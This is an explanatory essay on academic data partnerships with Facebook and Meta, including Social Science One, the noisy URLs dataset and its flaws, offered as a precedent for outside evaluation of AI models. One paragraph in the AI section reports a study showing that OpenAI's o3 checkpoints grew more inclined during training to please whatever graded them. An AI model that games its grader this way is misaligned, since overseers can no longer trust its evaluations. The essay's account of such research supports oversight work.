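# Academic research partnerships with social media companies as a precedent for evaluating AI

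## Why do academics need a company's cooperation, and what does it cost them?

In academic research partnerships with social media companies, university researchers study a platform with data, access or staff time from the company that runs it. The three best-known examples date from 2018 to 2024 and involve Facebook and Instagram, which belong to Meta (called Facebook until 2021). Two professors founded Social Science One to pass Facebook data to outside researchers. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, academics and company staff changed what some users saw and measured the effects. CrowdTangle was a company-owned tool for searching public posts. Researchers who want to study AI models now face a similar problem, because developers hold much of the evidence they need.

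Platform data means the records a social media company holds of what its users post, see and do. Anyone can read a public post, but only the company has data on how many people scrolled past it, who they were and why the feed showed it to them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) calls access to such data a prerequisite for research into the platforms themselves.

### How researchers got data, and how they lost it

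For about a decade, most academics got company data through an application programming interface (API), a software "middleman" (Fortune, 2023) that lets outside programs request it. A researcher writes a short program that requests, for example, every public post with a certain hashtag, and the company's server sends the posts back. Companies built APIs for business uses, such as letting a firm upload its videos to YouTube automatically. Research was a side benefit, as *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) points out, although Twitter later added a version for academics.

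The platforms' APIs had a large side benefit for research. One Australian project followed the public activity of all 3.7 million Twitter accounts in the country. In *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues searched eight databases and counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, in fields from public health to engineering. Many scholars studying Facebook relied on Netvizz, a free tool an academic wrote to collect data through the company's API.

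Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted Facebook data to profile and target voters. It worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge psychologist who had a personality-quiz app. According to the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC (2019), the app collected Facebook data from people who took the quiz and from their friends, who had never used the app. After the story broke in March 2018, Facebook said up to 87 million people were affected. The FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users, and Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty over its own handling of privacy.

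Within weeks, Facebook restricted access to its data. On 4 April 2018 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (2018) that apps could no longer read event guest lists or group member lists, and that any future use of the API for public Pages would need Facebook's approval. The company shut Instagram's old API the same day, almost four months ahead of schedule. Netvizz had to go through a new review and failed it, and Facebook did not explain why. According to *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, an open letter that researchers published in Internet Policy Review that month, thousands of social scientists had been using API data from Facebook and other platforms.

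The media scholar Axel Bruns, in *After the 'APIcalypse'* (2019), suspects that the platforms used the scandal to frustrate critical research. The chronology gives him some support. Facebook had already stopped new apps from collecting friends' profiles in 2014, though it let existing apps continue for a while, so the 2018 limits on public Pages restricted a different kind of access from the one Kogan had used. But Facebook had reason to worry about privacy, because data had left its systems through an approved channel and it had no means of getting the data back. Kogan, who passed the data on, held a university post, though he maintains that he built the app for Cambridge Analytica and not as a scholar. *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments* (Bruns and Vodden, 2026) grants that the privacy concerns are valid but argues that platforms have overstated them,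 since real harm from academics sharing datasets is very rare. The platforms may have sincerely wanted to protect privacy and also found it convenient to limit critical research, and the public evidence does not settle how much each mattered.

### Access or freedom to publish

The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily, the founders of Social Science One, began negotiating with Facebook a few days after the scandal. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) write that a researcher needs complete access to a firm's data, people, policies, procedures and systems, as well as freedom to publish without the firm's prior approval. They say firms will not give both to the same person. Employees and consultants get the access but must ask before they publish. Outside academics can publish what they like but lack the means to find much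 out, and they write that "academic independence without necessary data generates little value".

King and Persily argue that researchers need more than the data, because a sound inference depends on the whole chain of evidence from the world to the data, and some of that evidence is known only inside the company. Suppose a researcher receives a table in which shares of a news site fall by a third in one week. Readers may have lost interest, or the company may have changed how it ranks posts, removed a network of fake accounts or begun to count shares differently. The table would look the same in each case, so only someone who knows what the company did that week can tell these explanations apart.

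Older partnerships in the natural sciences dealt with this more easily, because the company often settled for prepublication review. This lets the company read a paper before it is published and object, for example to a passage that reveals a trade secret, but the authors decide what to do about the objection. Prepublication approval goes further and lets the company stop or change the paper.

A company's power to approve publication can distort a literature even when every published paper is honest. For example, if ten of twenty sound studies find that a product causes harm and the company blocks six of those ten, readers see four papers that find harm and ten that don't. Checking those fourteen papers, however carefully, will not reveal the other six. King and Persily call this selection bias. They add that the topic matters, since a consultant studying a question far from the firm's core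 products may have little trouble publishing.

Companies have reasons for wanting some control over research, and King and Persily take them seriously. A company has legal duties to its users, may be involved in a lawsuit, and has secrets to keep from competitors. King and Persily think no company would, or legally could, let academics analyse whatever they wished. These are reasons to rule out certain topics in advance and to check manuscripts for personal data, but not to let a company veto unwelcome results. King and Persily did not offer Facebook a veto. Social Science One was meant to give access to one group of academics and the freedom to publish to another.

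### Money, data, inside knowledge and the right to continue

A researcher who has escaped prepublication approval may still depend on the company in four ways.

Money is the easiest part of a company's cooperation to replace. Eight charitable foundations provided the first funds for Social Science One's research so that Facebook would not have to. Across the field, though, ties to industry are common. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had worked with their staff, recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Only 20% of the articles showed any such link in the text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests,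 42% had one.

Those figures count joint papers with company employees as well as grants, and joint papers were the more common tie. They include a Google grant even if the paper is about Facebook. A tie also doesn't show that a result is wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) raises the subtler worry that a company can bias the field by supporting scientists whose honest methods tend to give results it likes, even if it never interferes with their work.

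Researchers who get their funding elsewhere still depend on the company for data. The company usually holds the only full copy, so outsiders have nothing to check the data against. API terms typically require researchers to delete whatever the platform has since removed. This makes sense for privacy, but it also means that a study of hate speech will undercount it, because the worst posts are the most likely to have been removed. A growing number of platforms offer "clean rooms", company-hosted systems where researchers can analyse the data but export little more than summary statistics.

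Inside knowledge is harder to share than a dataset, and companies have shared less of it. The old APIs provided a good deal of data on what people posted but very little on what they saw. Platforms had internal tools for testing their ranking algorithms and for years gave outsiders nothing comparable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this pushed research towards user behaviour and away from platform design. Their argument is consistent with their survey of journals, which found that ties to industry were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and sparse in work on platform dynamics. That is a correlation, and researchers without inside access may choose topics that don't require it.

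Finally, academics need the company's permission to continue. A platform can alter or close its API whenever it likes, as Mimizuka and colleagues note. Twitter did so in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. The company needed revenue, and Musk said that scammers had been abusing the API. The price of the top tier rose to $42,000 a month. Murtfeldt and colleagues found that the number of studies based on Twitter data had been growing by a median of 25% a year, and then fell by 13%. They expect a further drop, because much of the research published in 2024 probably used data from before the change. The risk of losing official access may also make some researchers hesitate to publish results from public posts they collected with their own automated tools.

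In 2022, an academic studying Twitter could have had a government grant, a free API key and no duty to show anyone a draft, and still have lost the project when Twitter began charging for API access.

### What an outsider can test on an AI model

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how it affects its users. As with platforms, the possible tests depend on what the tester can access. With black-box access, a tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current evaluations by third parties. Deeper access means anything beyond that, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour), copies saved earlier in its training, internal documents, or logs of what users typed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) states that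 any access beyond the black box requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

Academics can study some AI models without the developer's cooperation, an option they never had with social media platforms. Some developers, including the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish details of their systems, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that this lets outsiders evaluate the models independently. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can examine its internals without asking permission, but the download does not include a record of how people use the model.

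Besides access to a model, evaluators need information about it and time to test it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate matters and finds outside evaluators short of both. The safety lab Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers are cautious about deeper access, chiefly because it could leak trade secrets or help someone get round a model's safeguards, and because preventing that takes staff time.

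Plenty of useful work needs only black-box access. A political scientist who wants to know how often a chatbot correctly answers questions about voter registration can write five hundred of them, send them through the developer's API, mark the answers and publish the score, whatever it is. Another team can repeat the test for as long as the developer keeps that version of the model available. A version is one fixed state of a model, and a single product name may cover several. Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that caps on the number of requests can leave a sample too small to support a conclusion.

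An outside researcher can put any number of questions to a chatbot, but she needs logs of real use to see what other people ask it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew on such logs. The team came from OpenAI's economic research group and included the Harvard economist David Deming, and it used 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. An outsider could survey users instead, but would be measuring what people remember and are willing to admit.

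Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, are even harder to get. Apollo Research and OpenAI used them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to find out whether training teaches a model to please whatever is grading it. They took checkpoints from the training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. They trained copies further on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader would reward, then measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged. On some coding and alignment tasks, the tendency to follow the grader grew during training. That growth can't be seen in the finished o3, the only version the public ever had.

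OpenAI took part in both studies, and neither could have started without its consent. An academic who wants logs, checkpoints or internal documents from an AI developer is therefore in much the same position as an academic studying Facebook after April 2018. What can be predicted about such studies from academics' experience with social media companies?

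## How was Social Science One meant to work, and why did the data take twenty months?

In Social Science One, King and Persily kept the split between insiders with access and outsiders with the freedom to publish, but put academics on both sides. A commission of senior scholars would have the company's confidence, and separately chosen researchers, the grantees, would get selected data and publish what they found.

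### The commission and the grantees

More than 80 academics joined the commission as advisers, but only a core group was to sign confidentiality agreements. Under King and Persily's plan, Facebook would treat the core members as insiders and answer any question relevant to the research about its data, products and policies. In exchange, they would need the company's approval to publish anything based on what they saw, and they could not apply for the project's grants. This is one reason King and Persily wanted senior scholars, whose careers would suffer less from a year of work that yields no papers. Foundations, rather than Facebook, would pay the core members.

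Suppose the commission wanted to know whether fact-checkers' warnings reduce the sharing of false stories. Its core members would first ask Facebook's data scientists which records existed and what was wrong with them. They would then pick a dataset that could answer the question and announce a grant competition. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent nonprofit, would run the peer review and arrange a separate ethics review, and the commission would then choose the winners. The winners' universities would sign a contract with Facebook that Social Science One had already negotiated. The winners would then analyse the data, mostly on secure servers, and publish their results.

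Because core members knew what Facebook had to keep secret, they could turn down a proposal that conflicted with a confidential lawsuit without telling the applicant about the lawsuit. They could also vouch for the data. If a change in Facebook's ranking caused a sudden drop in sharing, a core member could find that out and warn the grantees, as long as the warning didn't reveal a trade secret.

Grantees and readers would have to trust the commission on much of this, so King and Persily required it to announce publicly if Facebook withheld anything the commission needed for the agreed topic. The commission did not need Facebook's permission to do so.

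The eight foundations ranged politically from the Charles Koch Foundation to the Omidyar Network. They pooled their money so that no study depended on a single donor. They had no vote on grants and paid researchers through the SSRC. King and Persily hoped that people who distrusted some of the foundations would see the advantage of including all of them.

### The powers Facebook kept

Facebook and the foundations chose the co-chairs, and Facebook had to agree to the general topic. It could intervene if a project would break the law, interfere with a lawsuit, violate users' privacy, or compromise proprietary information or the company's "competitive standing". That last ground is broad, since almost any damaging finding about Facebook might help a competitor. King and Persily reply that charities and governments also limit what their grants may cover, and that Social Science One could tell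 the public if Facebook abused these powers.

Facebook announced the project in April 2018. Its announcement, *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media's Impact* (Schrage and Ginsberg, 2018), described the focus as "entirely forward looking" and named upcoming elections in Brazil, India, Mexico and the United States. The project did not cover the 2016 US presidential election or the Brexit referendum, the votes that had raised the most suspicion about Facebook.

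Facebook's contract with researchers, the *Research Data Agreement*, set unusually favourable terms for academics who wanted to publish. Persily and Tucker (2020) point out in *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research* that academics who had worked with Facebook data through special arrangements often needed the company's approval to publish. The new contract gave Facebook thirty days to check a draft, solely for confidential information or personal data, after which the researchers could publish. Schrage and Ginsberg had promised that Facebook would have no right to "review or approve" findings, but the contract did give it a narrow right to review. In *Research Data Agreement*, a guide for applicants with the same title as the contract, King and Persily promised to report publicly if Facebook abused that right.

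The contract gave Facebook control over nearly every aspect of access to the data. A grantee had to request the data, and if Facebook turned the request down, it could accept or reject a revised version "in its sole discretion". Facebook decided how researchers would get access and for how long, supplied the data "as is", and had no deadline. Either side could end the agreement with thirty days' notice. The researchers got some protection. Facebook would defend them against legal claims if it had disclosed personal data unlawfully, and they would not be at fault for an unfinished project if Facebook had refused them the data.

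Social Science One's *Our Facebook Partnership* said that Facebook could reject proposals only if they broke the law or endangered users' privacy. Facebook stayed out of the vote on proposals. But apart from the money, a team that won a grant and then could not get the data was hardly better off than a team whose proposal had failed. Social Science One complained publicly about delays that affected all the grantees, not about Facebook refusing data to a particular critic.

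### From two months to twenty

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in April 2018 that he hoped for the first results by the end of that year, according to The New York Times' *Ahead of 2020, Facebook Falls Short on Plan to Share Data*. In July, Social Science One and the SSRC invited proposals to study a dataset of web links that people had shared on Facebook. The dataset was to show how many people of various kinds had been exposed to each link. King and Persily thought they would need about two months to prepare the data.

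That same week the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the FTC to block the transfer. EPIC argued that the transfer probably violated Facebook's 2011 consent decree, as MediaPost's *FTC Urged To Stop Facebook From Sharing Data With Researchers* reported. The decree settled claims that Facebook had misled users about privacy.

About six months after the July launch, Social Science One announced that Facebook could not yet deliver the dataset. In April 2019, King and Persily attributed the delay to rows that would have covered so few people that a malicious researcher might, in theory, have worked out what one of them had seen. The co-chairs now planned to release the data in stages, beginning with a "URLs-light" version that left out who had seen each link. They expected the full version that summer.

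Schrage and Nayak (2019) wrote in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* that Facebook played no part in choosing the first grantees. The awards, announced in April 2019, went to more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries. As a stopgap, the grantees got immediate access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's archive of political advertisements, though they had applied to use neither. King and Persily warned them to be "mindful of the risks to their time", because nobody could promise when the main dataset would arrive or what it would contain. *Preserving privacy while fostering meaningful research on elections and democracy* (DeGregorio, Hillenbrand and colleagues, 2019) reports that in June more than 50 researchers attended a training session on the secure system Facebook had built for them.

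On 27 August 2019, the foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the promised data by 30 September. They wrote, in a letter that the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) made public, that the 83 scholars selected by then had "only a portion of what they were told they could expect" and that some could not complete their approved research at all. The SSRC immediately stopped reviewing proposals and committed to paying current grantees in full whatever happened. In a joint reply, Social Science One and Facebook thanked the funders for their help over a "planned one year term" and promised that the work would continue.

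Facebook opened another dataset to the researchers in September, which the Hewlett Foundation welcomed. But the dataset fell short of what the funders had hoped for, and they decided not to extend their support. Their grant programme was to close at the end of the year. On 11 December, the co-chairs and European advisory committee of Social Science One called the situation "untenable". They described the light dataset as "extremely limited in scientific value" and doubted that they could make substantial progress under the current model.

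Two months later, on 12 February, Nayak (2020) announced in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* that researchers could now use a fuller dataset of more than 38 million links, with figures on how many people had seen, clicked and shared them. The co-chairs said the work had taken twenty months, roughly the time from the call for proposals to the release.

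### Privacy law and who would pay for a mistake

King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, call Facebook's reading of privacy law the greatest barrier they faced. The dispute was over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that came into force in 2018, and Facebook's consent decree with the FTC. Facebook sometimes argued that these rules stopped researchers from analysing data about individuals, even after the company had removed names or combined the records into totals.

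The co-chairs thought this was wrong, and cited recent guidance on research from the EU's data protection supervisor. They had planned to protect users by combining the figures for each link, vetting the researchers and monitoring every analysis, and they believed that was enough. AlgorithmWatch's *Study debunks Facebook's GDPR Claims* has since reached a similar conclusion about European law. The study it presents, conducted with the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, points to health and environmental research as a model for sharing sensitive data lawfully.

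In the United States, the FTC did not publicly address how the decree applied to academics until 2021, after Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements. Facebook had cited privacy obligations, but ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reports that an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the decree had not required the ban. The letter shows that Facebook was capable of reading the decree more strictly than the regulator did, though it does not settle what Facebook could have given Social Science One, because the New York University researchers collected their data from volunteers through a browser add-on.

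In 2018 and 2019, though, Facebook had no such letter. It had a formal complaint from EPIC about this project and, from 2019, the $5 billion penalty. King and Persily admit that they would not have been liable if a court had rejected their interpretation. If Facebook shared the data, academics would gain a dataset and Facebook some goodwill if the co-chairs were right about the law, but Facebook alone would face the regulators if they were wrong. A cautious company lawyer could refuse on those grounds without considering what the research might find.

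Persily, a law professor, thought Facebook's lawyers were sincere, though he disagreed with them throughout. He told a reporter, in remarks quoted by Stanford Law School, that academics were "deeply frustrated" but that the privacy objections were not frivolous. *Platform Transparency* (Persily, 2022), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, still called them "sincerely held concerns". By then he had resigned as co-chair and was urging Congress to force platforms to share data, so he had little reason to flatter the company.

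The December 2019 statement touched on two weak points in Facebook's position. The company was still approving businesses for access to its APIs while most academics had none, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that privacy law left it no choice. The signatories also asked Facebook, Google and Twitter for formal written analyses of the legal barriers they were citing. Outside lawyers could have used these to check whether the law prohibited sharing the data or the companies were choosing to be cautious.

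Neither side persuaded the other, but after more than a year of discussion it became clear that Facebook would accept differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to data so that no one can tell whether a given person's action is in it. King and Persily, who call this "a technological solution to a political problem", did not think the law required it, but regulators seemed comfortable with the method and the US Census Bureau was using it. The noise made the data less precise, which the co-chairs accepted because, as they put it, "the original data is not on offer".

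### An unready company

Facebook missed the first delivery date, in the autumn of 2018, probably because it had promised something it had no means of delivering. The fine cannot explain this delay because the FTC settlement came the following year, although the Cambridge Analytica scandal already affected everything Facebook did with user data. King and Persily write that the company's legal, engineering and data science systems were not ready for a project of this size. Social Science One reported in August 2019 that Facebook had recognised only after the call for proposals that it would have to build a secure research system from scratch. Zuckerberg had endorsed the plan to Congress, and scholars had written proposals for a specific dataset, before anyone had established that Facebook could safely provide it.

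Facebook then spent heavily to catch up. Nayak says it contributed more than $11 million and more than 20 full-time staff over two years, making it the project's largest contributor. The co-chairs repeatedly praised these employees. The spending is good evidence that Facebook meant to deliver something, though it doesn't show that every part of the company wanted to.

The project's staff could not release the data until legal, privacy, security and other teams had agreed at each critical stage, and many questions went up to several senior executives. King and Persily later wrote that much of the twenty months was spent getting different groups inside Facebook "on the same page". This helps to explain how the company could be sincere and still be so late. Zuckerberg could make a public commitment and a dedicated team could work hard on it, but a lawyer on another team could still object. That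 lawyer risked little by delaying a release, but would have been held responsible if it had gone wrong.

Some people close to the project suspected Facebook's motives. One unnamed source told BuzzFeed News that Facebook was offering less data because it feared opening "a Pandora's box" (*Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting*, 2019). Joshua Tucker, a New York University professor whose team was also waiting, told the same reporter that he did not think Facebook was "stalling for the sake of stalling". Neither account is conclusive, because the source provided no document to support the belief and Tucker still needed Facebook's cooperation.

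The release is some evidence against deliberate obstruction. The 2020 dataset included figures on how many people had seen each link, and King and Persily write that no internet company had ever given academics that kind of information. A company determined to hide its effect on elections would have had reason to withhold those figures. Fear of bad findings may still have made some executives slower to approve the release, and no public evidence rules that out. But the legal dispute and the number of people who could block a release are enough to explain most of the delay, even if everyone was acting in good faith.

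### Which promises could anyone enforce?

Facebook kept two of its main promises. The co-chairs confirmed in 2020 that it had let them approve researchers without interfering and had not demanded the right to approve anyone's findings. King and Persily considered these terms central to their model, and securing them was a real achievement because companies had seldom agreed to them. The terms had not yet been tested much, since the grantees had only just received the data most likely to produce embarrassing results. They were also easier to keep than the promise of data, because Facebook only had to leave the academics alone, whereas delivering the data required several departments to act and to accept a risk.

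The duty to report publicly worked in part. Social Science One publicly reported the shortfall several times, and outsiders know much of this history from those reports. But the co-chairs had to judge when a delay became a broken promise, and they were slow to call it one. In early 2019 they reminded readers that they had to announce it if Facebook reneged, for example by hiding embarrassing data, but said they did not believe this was happening.

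In an April 2019 post full of praise for Facebook's staff, King and Persily admitted that they had only just begun to receive the data they needed to check whether the new privacy tools would spoil the research. The project had launched a year earlier, and its central idea was that the commission would see everything. Their own model called for a prominent public statement if the commission did not get what it needed, but they disclosed this failure in the middle of a progress report.

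The co-chairs held back for understandable reasons. They were supposed to police Facebook while also trying to get data from it for dozens of scholars who were counting on them, and a harsh statement might have ended the company's cooperation. When the funders issued their ultimatum, Social Science One responded jointly with Facebook. It made its bluntest criticism in December, after the funders had decided to leave.

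The foundations were freer to speak but had little to bargain with. Their money went to academics, so Facebook lost no funding when the foundations withdrew. It did stand to lose the credit for a prestigious partnership. The September dataset appeared within the funders' deadline, and their pressure may have sped up its release, but the full data took another four and a half months.

Facebook faced no contractual penalty for being late either. King told BuzzFeed News that the big platforms understood they might not be able to keep profiting from their data unless they used it for the public good. He was in effect relying on the threat of regulation, but regulation would apply to all the platforms whether or not any one of them had kept its word to researchers. By 2022 Persily had concluded that companies will always think the drawbacks of sharing data outweigh the benefits until a law requires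 them to share it.

The lack of a deadline mattered more because Facebook had limited the project to future elections. In April 2018 Schrage and Ginsberg named four, in Brazil, India, Mexico and the United States, and all four took place before the full dataset was ready.

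## Could researchers trust the data Facebook released?

The dataset of links that researchers finally received in February 2020 held more than 10 trillion values. According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, the company built it from about a billion gigabytes of raw records, covering January 2017 to July 2019. But it differed from actual activity on Facebook. The company had deliberately added random noise and left out links that few people had shared publicly, and it told researchers about both. It had also left out about half of its American users by mistake, which researchers learned only in September 2021.

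The data came in two tables. One described each link, giving its address and title, when someone first posted it, whether fact-checkers had rated it, and how many users had reported it as spam, false news or hate speech. The other counted the people who had viewed, clicked, liked, shared or commented on it. Meta's *Private environment data tables* also lists a count of people who shared a link without clicking on it. Facebook split these counts by month, country, age bracket and gender. For the United States, it also split them by political leaning, which it estimated from the Pages a user was connected to and placed on a five-step scale from liberal to conservative. A single row might give the number of moderately liberal American men aged 35 to 44 who clicked on a certain article in March 2018.

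Researchers could do a lot with this data. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) used a later version to track how Americans engaged with popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement began to rise in 2018 and to fall in 2020. Around both turning points, the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with grew further apart and its average quality dropped. The turning points roughly coincided with known changes to Facebook's news feed, but elections and the pandemic make it hard to identify the cause.

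### Noise of a known size

Differential privacy can protect everything a person did or just each single action. Facebook chose to protect actions, such as one user clicking on one link. This is weaker, because small clues about thousands of actions can add up. According to *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism*, a 2022 paper that used the dataset as a test case, Facebook therefore added enough noise to give a stated level of protection even to a user more active than 99% of the others. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) calls the arrangement a "principled compromise".

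A number called epsilon measures the strength of the protection, and a lower epsilon means more privacy. Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, gives an epsilon of 0.41 for each type of action, which applied to 99% of users. Apart from a very small allowance for failure, this means the data can change the odds of a guess about someone by a factor of at most about 1.5 (e to the power of 0.41). If you thought there was a 50% chance that your neighbour had clicked on a story, the click counts could raise that to at most about 60%. For all types of action together, epsilon was 1.69 for 96.6% of users, which could raise the same 50% to about 84%.

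Facebook added a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, to every count. In the company's examples, this noise has a standard deviation of 22 for "likes", so about two thirds of the published figures fall within 22 of the true count. If five people in a group liked an article, the published count could easily be 30 or minus 15.

Adding up many rows helps because the errors partly cancel out, but only if the rows contain real activity. A link from January 2017 could have 651 rows for each country outside the United States, one for every combination of 31 months, seven age categories and three gender categories. The noise in the link's total likes would have a standard deviation of about 560, which is negligible for an article with 50,000 likes but more than double the total for one with 200. Most engagement comes within a month of the first post, so Meta advised researchers to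 discard the later months. With the 21 rows of a single month, the standard deviation falls to about 100.

Noise causes a subtler problem in regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more shares a link gets for each additional like. Noise in the likes moves rows left or right on the graph without changing their shares, so the line that best fits them becomes flatter. On average, and writing x for the original likes:

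estimated slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(noise))

If the likes and the noise both have a variance of 4, the estimate is half the true slope. More data doesn't help, because the researcher only gets a more precise estimate of the wrong number. (Noise in the shares would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.)

King worked out a correction with Georgina Evans, then a doctoral student at Harvard. Their method, published as *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (2022), depends on Facebook having disclosed how much noise it added. In the example, the researcher sees likes with a variance of 8 and subtracts the 4 known to be noise. Dividing by 4 instead of 8 doubles the slope, which corrects it, but also doubles its random error. The researcher would need at least twice as many rows to be as precise as someone with the original data.

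With several explanatory variables, uncorrected noise can change the sign of a result as well as shrink it. Meta's *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, a guide to the software that corrects for the noise, includes an invented example in which the true slopes are 12 and −3. Ordinary regression on the noisy data gives about 3.6 and +0.2. The two variables are correlated, so when noise hides part of the first one's effect, some of that effect shows up in the second one's slope and makes it positive.

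The software handled linear and logistic regression but not ratios, which researchers need to find, for example, what share of a group's clicks went to unreliable sites. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II* (2020), Evans and King extended the method to proportions and weighted averages. The extension worked well in their simulations, but it relies on the noise being moderate compared with the counts.

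Studies of popular sites met that condition easily. Fraxanet and colleagues studied only the 1% of domains with the most views, which accounted for over 77% of all views of links in the US. The totals they divided by had a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 100,000, while an earlier study had accepted a ratio of 16. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) also judged the noise low enough to estimate how popular news sources were. The noise was a much bigger problem for researchers interested in a small disinformation campaign, with a few hundred interactions on each link. It limited what researchers could study, but Facebook disclosed its size, so they could work out which questions they could still answer with the data.

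### Links that few people shared publicly

Many of those less popular links were not in the dataset. Facebook included a link only if about 100 or more users had shared it publicly. This excluded links that people send to a few friends, such as a link to a photo album or a personal payment page. The address alone could expose those people, even with noise added to the counts.

This cut-off got less attention than the noise but distorted some results far more. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with records from Nielsen, which tracked the desktop browsing of a representative panel of Americans. They randomly sampled 1,000 links that panellists had opened from Facebook's feed in December 2018 and counted a link as fake news if it led to one of 624 sites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified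 as false, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan.

Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks in the panel but 10% in Facebook's dataset. To find out whether the cut-off was responsible, Allen and colleagues looked up each of the panel's links in the dataset. The dataset contained 84% of the fake news links, half of the links to other news, and 23% of the rest. The sample began with about 25 fake news links, 240 links to other news and 735 others. The cut-off left about 21, 120 and 170, which raised the share of fake news to about 7%.

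Fake news met the cut-off because its publishers want people to share it publicly. Someone may click on a shoe advertisement without ever thinking of sharing it. Among the 2,000 most popular domains, retail sites received 7.7% of clicks in the panel but 1.0% in the dataset, and game sites received 2.9% in the panel but 0.1% in the dataset.

The estimate of 2.5% is rough because it rests on about 25 links. But researchers at Facebook then checked the links that outsiders could not see and found an effect in the same direction. The cut-off had reduced 16.2 billion links to 38.2 million. It removed about half of all public shares but less than 1% of the public shares of stories that fact-checkers had rated false, so the proportion of false stories among public shares doubled, from 0.091% to 0.185%. These percentages are much lower because Facebook counted only individual stories rated false,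 not everything from a suspect site. Allen declared a significant financial interest in Facebook, and the finding favoured the company, but the main comparison used Nielsen's data rather than Facebook's.

Nobody could correct for the cut-off as Evans and King had corrected for the noise, because the dataset had no information about the missing links. Allen and colleagues advised against comparing kinds of content that people share publicly at different rates. They also warned against comparing countries, since a false story is more likely to reach 100 shares in India than in a small country. Researchers could still study widely shared partisan news in the United States without making such comparisons. For future releases, Allen and colleagues suggested giving only the domain names of rarely shared links, or dropping the cut-off and relying on noise.

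### The missing half of American users

In August 2021, Facebook published its first Widely Viewed Content Report. *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021) describes it as a quarterly report on what American users were seeing in their feeds. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the report with the dataset. He found that the two did not match, Engadget reported, and told Facebook.

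The cause became public on 10 September, when the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook had told researchers the figures covered everyone. The company apologised, blamed a technical error and said a full correction would take weeks. It said the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate.

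Persily, by then a former co-chair, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises", according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Researchers had been publishing work based on the data for well over a year.

Allen and colleagues had published their comparison only weeks earlier. Facebook's academic partnerships team invited them to review it and gave them access to the corrected data, and both teams repeated the analysis. Allen and colleagues' *Addendum* (2022) gives these shares of clicks for December 2018:

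| | Nielsen panel | Facebook dataset, original | Facebook dataset, corrected | Nielsen panel, only links found in the Facebook dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

After the correction, the dataset still showed almost three times as much fake news as the panel, down from four times. The cut-off alone would produce the remaining gap, since applying the same cut-off to the panel gives 7%, the same figure as in the corrected dataset. The match is this exact partly by luck, because the panel's 7% is based on only about 21 links, but it supports the paper's original explanation.

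The missing users had no detectable political leaning, and they clicked on fake news less than the others. If they made half of all clicks, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 10% for the users Facebook had included. The error therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, and a company trying to mislead researchers would be unlikely to leave these users out. Facebook also seems to have trusted the data. About a week before news of the error broke, a spokesperson responded to a critical study of misinformation by citing research based on this dataset, according to Business Insider.

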